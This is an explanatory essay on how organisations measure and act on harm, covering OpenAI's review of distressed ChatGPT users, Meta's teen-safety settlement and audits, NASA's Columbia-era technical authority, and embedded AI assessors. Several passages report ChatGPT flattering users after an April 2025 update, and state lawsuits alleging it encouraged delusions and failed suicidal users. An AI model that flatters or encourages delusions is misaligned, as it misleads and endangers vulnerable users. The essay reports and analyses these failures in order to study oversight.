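Counting distressed users doesn't help any of them individually unless a person or program responds. OpenAI routes conversations about plans to hurt other people to a small team that can ban accounts, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. For users who might hurt themselves, the chatbot recommends a crisis line. In September 2025 the company said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

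Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, they could get through 480 people in a 40-hour week. At that rate, OpenAI would need roughly 2,500 reviewers to cover everyone who expresses suicidal intent in a week.

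Even with enough reviewers, a company must decide when they should act. In June 2025, a user in Canada spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's reviewers could involve the police only if they saw an immediate risk of serious physical harm.

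Management's decision is easy to fault in hindsight. If 10,000 users a year write something equally alarming and one of them is planning an attack, reporting them all would send the police after 9,999 people who aren't, some of whom might be writing fiction. But the company had options between calling the police and doing nothing. As with the pictures of Columbia's wing, it could first look for more information, for instance by having a specialist in threats read the user's other conversations.

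Privacy is a serious objection to this kind of searching, since many people tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else. If they expected a stranger to read their messages, some would stop asking for help. But *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people working for OpenAI already read some users' private prompts to improve the company's models, and that these can include sensitive personal information. It would be odd to accept that loss of privacy to improve a product but not to prevent a suicide.

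Software can do some of the reading. OpenAI has used AI judges to look for bad behaviour by its models across millions of conversations, and the judges sometimes found problems that users didn't seem to notice. This could help catch flattery, which people often mistake for objectivity. OpenAI would have to keep checking the judges against human readers, because an AI judge can become too lenient with newer models, as the Center for AI Safety found when using AI judges to assess freelance work.

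OpenAI has also tried to make ChatGPT better at tracking warning signs. After GPT-5 came out, a psychiatrist who had tested it said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. In 2026 the company began using short safety summaries to carry relevant context from one conversation to another. OpenAI says these made one model's responses 39% safer in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they can contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user, such as a crime novelist, as a threat for weeks.

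Alerting a relative is another way to get a person involved without hiring thousands of reviewers. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents if their child seems to be planning self-harm. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact too. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that alerts under the safeguards for teenagers had failed to reach parents. A company could test such alerts the way Bell Labs tested its exchanges, by regularly creating a false emergency and checking that the message gets through.

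### Asking teenagers about Instagram

A firm that runs a social feed can't rely on what users type to detect distress, because a girl who feels worse about her body after an hour on Instagram may not type anything. Complaints are a poor substitute. For example, a feed might have a million teenage users, 1,000 of whom report a post in a given week because it upset them. If the firm surveys 10,000 of its teenage users at random and 10% say that something on the feed made them feel bad about themselves that week, that implies about 100,000 teenagers, or 100 for every complaint. The survey can't prove that the feed caused lasting harm, but the firm can use it to decide what to investigate.

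Newspaper reports beginning in 2021 found that Meta knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls' (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company had consistently put profit before safety. He said it focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them, and pointed out that it earns nothing from people who put them down.

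Meta replied that giving teenagers a safe experience is "an absolute imperative" and that it was building on longstanding efforts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended its record in court. Since 2021 the company has added separate accounts for teenagers that restrict messages and content. Child safety experts and some former employees call these features superficial.

Meta could find out whether a new feature makes Instagram safer by introducing it for a random half of its teenage users first, then asking both halves about their experiences. If 10% of those without the feature and 9.9% of those with it had felt bad about themselves, the critics would be right that it did little to help. Neither a list of new features nor a former director's opinion can settle whether Instagram became safer.

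### What a count can stop

The organisations differed less in how much they knew than in what they had to do about it:

| Harm | Who counted it | Who saw the evidence | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam damage to the Shuttle | NASA, with gaps | Engineers and Shuttle managers | The next launch, if managers called it an anomaly |
| Distress among ChatGPT users, early 2025 | Nobody | Executives saw some emails | Nothing automatically |
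| Distress among ChatGPT users, after August 2025 | OpenAI, from a sample | OpenAI and the public | Nothing automatically, as far as the published accounts show |
| Harm to teenagers on Instagram | Meta had internal evidence | Meta, then the public through newspapers | Nothing automatically, as far as the published accounts show |

NASA came closest to having a rule that could have prevented the disaster. If managers had recorded the foam as an anomaly in October 2002, they would have had to deal with it before launching again. Even that might not have saved Columbia, because NASA had closed earlier anomalies on weak grounds. In 1992, it closed one two days before the next launch by declaring the damage an accepted risk.

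OpenAI could adopt a stricter version of NASA's rule, such as pausing the rollout of a new model if the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania rose by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%, until someone had read the conversations and explained the increase. It would need about 600,000 users on each model to have a good chance of detecting such a rise, according to the formula for A/B tests. About 84 more people would show these signs in the meantime, compared with more than 100,000 a week if OpenAI gave the model to everyone.

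Managers could still weaken such a rule by changing what counts as a sign, much as NASA's managers classed an anomaly as an "action". They would be under pressure to do so if the new model was also bringing people back. OpenAI had a goal to increase daily users in October 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no equivalent goal for reducing distress. A firm could make the rule harder to weaken by settling its definitions before each release and having an outsider apply them.

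Under Meta's settlement with the states, an independent auditor will assess how Meta introduces the new safety features and how well they work. Ortutay and Chan don't say whether the auditor can make Meta change a feature that fails.

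## Giving someone the power to overrule a growth or schedule target

A limit on harm does little good if the people who enforce it have a reason to ignore it. In October 2002, three months before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, the managers who decided that the latest loss of foam wasn't an anomaly also had a launch schedule to keep. An organisation can avoid this conflict by giving the decision to someone with no stake in the target. Courts and regulators can also impose limits, as they have begun to do with social media companies.

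### The Columbia board's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety and technical requirements, and granted its own waivers, which let a Shuttle fly without meeting a requirement. The programme had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. More than 36% of them, or about 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

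NASA did have safety offices, but they depended largely on the programmes they checked for their money. A safety manager who delayed a flight was holding up the people who paid her staff. Reviewers had objected to this for years:

| Year | Reviewer | Finding or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Rogers Commission, after Challenger | NASA needs an independent safety office with direct authority |
| 1990 | General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress | NASA still has no independent and effective safety organisation |
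| 1999 | A team assessing the Shuttle | The safety organisation isn't independent enough |
| 2002 | A task force on Shuttle contracts | An independent safety group should hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a flight |

NASA had responded to the first of these by creating a safety office at its headquarters, but the head of the office had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency.

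In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority that would set the Shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this proposal, Shuttle managers could not have downgraded the October 2002 foam loss to an "action" on their own.

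The drawing app's owners could do something similar with their limit of 200 children using the app after midnight. The head of notifications, whose reminder raises retention, shouldn't decide whether a night with 260 children breaks the limit. Someone else should decide that and approve any exceptions. That person would need analysts whose budget the growth team can't cut, and pay that doesn't depend on how many people open the app.

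### Submarines, reactors and rockets

The board took its model partly from the US Navy. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors on the Navy's ships and submarines, sets the operating limits that crews must follow. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many launch dates and budgets. The organisation records the reason for every technical requirement, so people are less likely to drop one just because they have forgotten its purpose.

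Naval Reactors also encourages dissent. If nobody dissents, its managers are responsible for examining the proposal critically themselves. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, a NASA manager took silence on a conference call as agreement.

The Navy's other programme, SUBSAFE, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. It covers the systems that keep a submarine from flooding and let it resurface. Managers can't relax its requirements without approval from both the group that owns them and a separate group that checks compliance.

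When the board reported, Naval Reactors had more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, its accident rate was therefore unlikely to be higher than about one in 1,800 reactor-years. That is much stronger evidence of safety than NASA had in January 1986, after 24 successful Shuttle flights. But the Navy also had many similar reactors to learn from, and SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure, so we can't tell from the Navy's record how much independent oversight contributed.

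The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks rockets for the US Air Force and sends a formal letter when one is ready to launch. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Air Force may have used better-tested rockets, so the checks probably don't account for the whole difference.

### Overruled in 2006

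NASA adopted the board's proposal and then loosened it. In 2005 it made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he authorised named engineers to approve technical decisions. Within about two years, NASA had given much of this authority to engineers and safety staff at its centres, who worked alongside the programmes they checked but did not report to them.

An early test came in June 2006, at the review before Discovery's next flight. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because foam might break off from another part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if they found damage, and that a delay would put more schedule pressure on later flights, since the Shuttle was due to retire in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor didn't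 appeal, because they accepted that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The reform had clearly improved communication. In 1986 the officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know that engineers had opposed it. In 2006 the objectors sat in the room, recorded their votes and heard the reasons for overruling them. But Griffin, who had the final say, was also responsible for the schedule. Discovery's safe return doesn't show that he was right, just as earlier safe landings hadn't shown that foam was harmless. His better argument was that the space station made a mistake less likely to be fatal.

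A technical authority also can't act on a danger that nobody recognises. In a chapter of *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history of spaceflight, Diane Vaughan notes that engineers wrote a series of memos about their worries over the O-rings before the Challenger accident. They left no such record about foam damage before Columbia, because NASA had treated it as a maintenance problem since the first flight. Vaughan argues that the causes lay in the whole organisation, including its budget, its ambitious goals and a "culture of production" that rewarded efficiency. An independent engineer might have objected to accepting the foam damage, but she would have had to question something her colleagues considered routine.

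### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about how much any such reform can achieve. High-reliability theorists such as Todd La Porte and Karl Weick argue that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology for long periods without a catastrophe. Charles Perrow, who set out normal accident theory in 1984 after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them.

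La Porte and his colleagues studied organisations with unusually good records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to *NASA Cultures*, he found that they have technical competence, strict quality checks and some spare capacity. They reward people for reporting errors instead of blaming them. They also need outside "watchers", such as congressional committees. La Porte doesn't think safety should always come first, though, because a Shuttle that never launches also fails its mission.

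Perrow's argument concerns systems whose parts affect each other in ways that operators can't foresee, and in which trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. The first property requires letting people on the spot decide, because only they can see what is happening. The second requires central control and rehearsed responses, because there is no time for discussion. Perrow thinks an organisation can't do both at once.

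Advocates of high reliability reply that some organisations switch between the two. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can halt flight operations. The board found that NASA could sometimes do this too. Mission Control had detailed rules and was very good at solving problems the rules didn't cover. But the engineers who analysed the foam strike had little connection to the managers in charge, so their independent work had little effect.

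In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to test the optimistic view. He found many close calls in organisations that seemed to have an excellent record. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it signalled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed planes. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Because the alarm was itself a safety device, Sagan doubts that adding more such devices always helps.

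The dispute is hard to settle with accident records, because Perrow's supporters can say that a reactor that has run safely for decades hasn't had its accident yet, and La Porte's can say that an organisation whose reactor melts down had stopped being reliable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used both theories. It thought high-reliability theory described the culture NASA needed, since managers who believe accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could prevent. It also took from normal accident theory the warning that extra layers of protection can make a system harder to understand.

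Perrow's two properties also help distinguish AI products from one another. Nobody can predict everything a chatbot will say, but a bad answer to one user seldom causes a bad answer to the next, so a firm usually has time to step in. AI agents that can change files and instruct each other are closer to AT&T's telephone network in 1990, where each switch that recovered knocked out others. For such agents, a firm needs a way to stop them quickly as well as a careful safety team.

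### Staff who can only persuade

Many technology companies employ people to look for ethical problems in AI products, but these people often have much less authority than the Navy's engineers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes three obstacles, based on interviews with people in this job. Product launches dominated their companies' priorities. Companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical concerns were hard to express as numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff needed to get anything done.

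As a result, raising a problem became personally risky. Suppose someone at the drawing app spends two months persuading the notifications team to delay its reminder. The team misses its target and blames her, and after a reorganisation she has to start again with a manager who has never heard of the problem. If she had the authority to enforce a written limit, her colleagues might still resent her, but she wouldn't need to win the same argument every quarter.

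Software workers who don't specialize in AI ethics face this problem too. For *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people working in software and interviewed 21. They found that even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns, because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure positions. These engineers had already noticed a problem, so training them to spot problems wouldn't have helped.

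Interviews like these can't show how often staff are right. A product manager might say that the same objections were vague, late or already answered. But the accounts fit OpenAI's release in April 2025 of a model update that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts, and Facebook's reluctance in 2020 to accept a lower engagement score in exchange for a better feed.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

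On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). That comes to $5,000 per violation. PYMNTS reports that the case grew partly out of a 2023 undercover operation in which investigators posed as children under 14 and received explicit material and messages from adults. Meta denied the state's allegations and said it would appeal, according to Brand Spur's *Meta Ordered To Pay $375 Million Over Child Safety Violations* (2026).

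A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of the young woman who said their products had got her hooked as a child, and awarded $6 million. Meta earns that much in about 12 minutes, so the award alone gave it little reason to change its products. But many other people were suing over similar harms, and each verdict was some indication of how a jury might decide the next case.

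Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, had been an obstacle to such cases. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that it doesn't block the state's claims about the design of Meta's products. A state may therefore be able to sue over features that increase engagement, such as those that keep a child watching for three hours, even though it can't easily sue over a dieting video that somebody uploaded.

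A jury can punish a company by awarding damages, but it doesn't specify how to make the product safer. In August, a New Mexico judge went further, setting up a $567 million fund to reduce the harm and limiting under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month.

### The consent judgment on Meta

The states' joint case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. It ended eight days later in a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. Meta admitted no liability. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the company maintained that its actions had been "reasonable and lawful at all times".

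PPC Land added up the payments in the settlement's exhibits and found that Meta must pay the 51 participating states and territories at least $12.19 billion over ten years, and at most $17.21 billion. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion. The difference is probably due to Texas, which made a separate agreement. American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives a combined total of about $18 billion for both agreements.

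The guaranteed annual instalments of $1.17 billion are roughly what Meta earns in 40 hours. The product changes could matter more, because several of them set numerical limits that an outsider can check:

| What the order limits | Requirement | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' daily use | Two hours by default, across Facebook and Instagram | Messages, and videos of at least 22 minutes |
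| Use at night | A default block from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messages |
| Reports of harmful content | A decision within six hours in 90% of cases | Whether the decision is right |
| Errors in age checks | At most 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds classed as adults | Adults classed as teenagers |

Like Bell Labs' limit on its telephone exchanges, these terms allow a stated amount of failure, and Meta has to design its systems to stay within it. The night block is a fixed barrier of the kind Leveson recommends.

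### What the numerical limits miss

The six-hour rule measures speed, not accuracy. If teenagers send Meta 100,000 reports, it can take any amount of time over 10,000 of them, which may well be the hardest cases, and still meet the target. It could also answer the other 90,000 quickly and get many of them wrong. It helps that teenagers can appeal when Meta finds no violation. An auditor could also recheck a random sample of decisions, much as telephone engineers counted wrongly connected calls as well as downtime.

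Age checks affect all the other protections. A 14-year-old whom Meta classifies as an adult gets no default time limit and no night block. The 3% limit allows this for 30 in every 1,000 users aged 13 to 15. If three of those 30 were scrolling after midnight, Meta would exceed the limit of one in 1,000 suggested earlier for an imaginary feed, even if the block worked for everyone else.

The 3% and 10% limits apply to commercial age checks and take effect within a year. If Meta uses its own methods, it may misclassify 7% of the younger group and 14% of the older one at first, then 5% and 10% after two years. For a million teenagers in each group, that means 210,000 misclassified as adults in the first stage and 150,000 in the second, compared with 130,000 under the commercial limits. In return for the looser limits, Meta must accept closer oversight of those methods.

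Repeated attempts can weaken an age check too. The order allows up to six completed attempts per method over two years. If a 16-year-old had a 10% chance of passing as an adult each time, and the attempts were independent, he would have a 47% chance of passing at least once. The real figure should be lower, because software would probably make similar estimates of the same face each time. Meta must also check again if somebody it has classed as an adult behaves like a teenager.

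Meta can misclassify fewer teenagers by treating more adults as teenagers, and PPC Land lists no limit on misclassifying adults. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the settlement requires more personal information from users of all ages and reduces young people's access to speech and culture. That objection applies even if the checks are perfectly accurate, because they could still require an adult to give up her anonymity.

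### Long videos, endless scrolling and other gaps

The exemption for long videos leaves Meta a way to keep teenagers watching. A teenager who has spent two hours on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video, then another. The states anticipated some workarounds, so Meta can't count a compilation of short clips or a video padded with a still image as a long video, and it can't recommend long videos to teenagers who have just reached the limit. But it can still invest in attracting longer videos. PPC Land points out that the order gives Meta a reason to do so, because only long videos let it increase viewing without using up a teenager's two hours.

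There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a documentary is less likely than a series of clips to lead to another hour of idle watching. The states could check whether it works by comparing how much teenagers watch before and after the change. Meta already has to tell supervising parents how much time their children spend on long videos. If the total barely falls because long videos replace short ones, a limit on all viewing would be better.

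Jennifer King, a privacy researcher quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), says the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but the default can still be a personalised one. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* argues that the deal doesn't change the system that produced the harmful features. The order limits how long the engagement-driven feed can run, but Meta can keep making that feed better at holding attention for the full two hours.

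Other critics object that the order relies on parents. A supervising parent can lift the two-hour limit, and Meta must then ask how long the change should last. This flexibility makes sense for a 17-year-old finishing a school project, but it is less helpful to a child whose parents give in to every request or have no time to learn the settings.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the settlement doesn't go as far as what his state had already won. The settlement's default time limit is stricter than New Mexico's 90 hours a month, which is about three hours a day. But the strength of each limit also depends on its exceptions, which differ between the two orders.

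Most importantly, the order sets no limit on harm itself. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified for the states, wants independent measurement of what young people experience and an obligation to improve it. The order requires Meta to hide like counts and pause long sessions, but Meta could comply fully and just as many teenagers might still feel worse about their bodies. The order could include a target measured by random survey, such as halving the share of teenagers who say Instagram made them feel bad about themselves that week.

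### Rivals and chatbots

Meta will pay about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and other conditions are met. If all three companies accept, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and two hours in total, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

This gives the states a strong reason to pursue Meta's rivals, which suits Meta. The company says that when teenagers can't use one app, "they simply move to another." The claim is self-serving, but a firm that acts alone may indeed lose users without children getting any more sleep. Companies could not use that excuse if they all had to follow the same rules.

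The agreement defines future rivals in a way that excludes AI chatbots. A teenager who reaches the Instagram limit can spend the rest of the evening with a companion app, and the states won't count that app, however popular it is, when they decide whether the whole industry has adopted the rules. Chatbots may be less harmful than feeds for most teenagers, but the order doesn't require anyone to study whether they are.

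### What Meta's auditor can do

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with most of the order. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor can examine the company's raw data, internal documents and systems, and interview its staff. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that the auditor can take concerns directly to the states.

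If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has 30 days to write a plan to correct it, and must get the auditor's approval and start carrying out the plan within 90 days of the finding. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. So the auditor can reject a poor repair plan, but its powers are much narrower than those the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted for NASA's technical authority. It can't set the requirements, and nothing in PPC Land's account suggests that Meta needs its approval before launching a new feature.

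The auditor's independence has limits too. Meta can challenge the auditor's costs as excessive, although the auditor sets the work plan if the two sides can't agree. This arrangement is better than the one NASA's safety offices had because a court order backs the budget, but the auditor still has to keep asking the company it is examining for money and information.

The public will see only a summary of each final report, and the first is more than a year away. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents won't be able to judge the data for themselves. Outside researchers won't be able to check the auditor's methods either. The order also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, but the auditor doesn't check those statements, and the states can enforce the ban only if most of the committee agrees.

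### European findings on addictive design

On 10 July 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission cited the design of the apps, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. Meta can respond to these accusations before the Commission reaches a decision.

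The maximum fine under the Act is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, that would be about $15.5 billion at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the total cost of the American settlement, but the settlement gives Meta ten years to pay, and the fine would not.

The European law also puts more of the burden of proof on the company. An American state has to show that Meta deceived people or acted unfairly, usually years after the harm, whereas a platform in Europe has to look for risks and deal with them while it operates. That is closer to how a safety engineer works, though the Commission's findings came long after autoplay and infinite scroll had become common features. A duty to assess risks won't protect anyone if the company writes a reassuring assessment and regulators take five years to challenge it.

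### State suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of rushing out models with too little safety testing.

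They present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to increase engagement and make users dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and Oregon joined on 17 November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

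No court has ruled on these claims, and the public evidence supports some parts better than others. The April 2025 update shows that ChatGPT was sycophantic, but not that OpenAI trained it to flatter people to keep them using it. OpenAI's reply is true but doesn't settle much, because OpenAI doesn't say how often ChatGPT may fail a suicidal teenager.

Lawsuits about deception may discourage companies from publishing safety figures, because a company is easier to sue if it has made specific claims about safety or published figures that contradict its advertising. The public needs figures like OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing the next estimate. A law requiring every large chatbot company to report such figures would remove the advantage of withholding them.

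### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work before any lawsuit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

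OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of subjects and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Embedded assessors could notice problems that a court would learn about only years later. If METR's staff had been inside OpenAI in April 2025, with access to the chat channel where testers discussed the flattering update, they could have asked why nobody had measured sycophancy. They also have no target for daily users to meet. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while these assessors are there because the companies invited them. A company that dislikes their reports could narrow their access or choose somebody else next time.

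An assessor's main power is to publish, so timing matters. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months, and an assessor finishes a critical report on the day of a release. If the company asks the assessor to delay publication by a month, hundreds of millions of people could use the model for half of its time as the newest version before they learn what the assessor found. The company could avoid this by agreeing in advance not to release a model until the assessor's report is public, and to hold the release after any serious finding until somebody has explained it.
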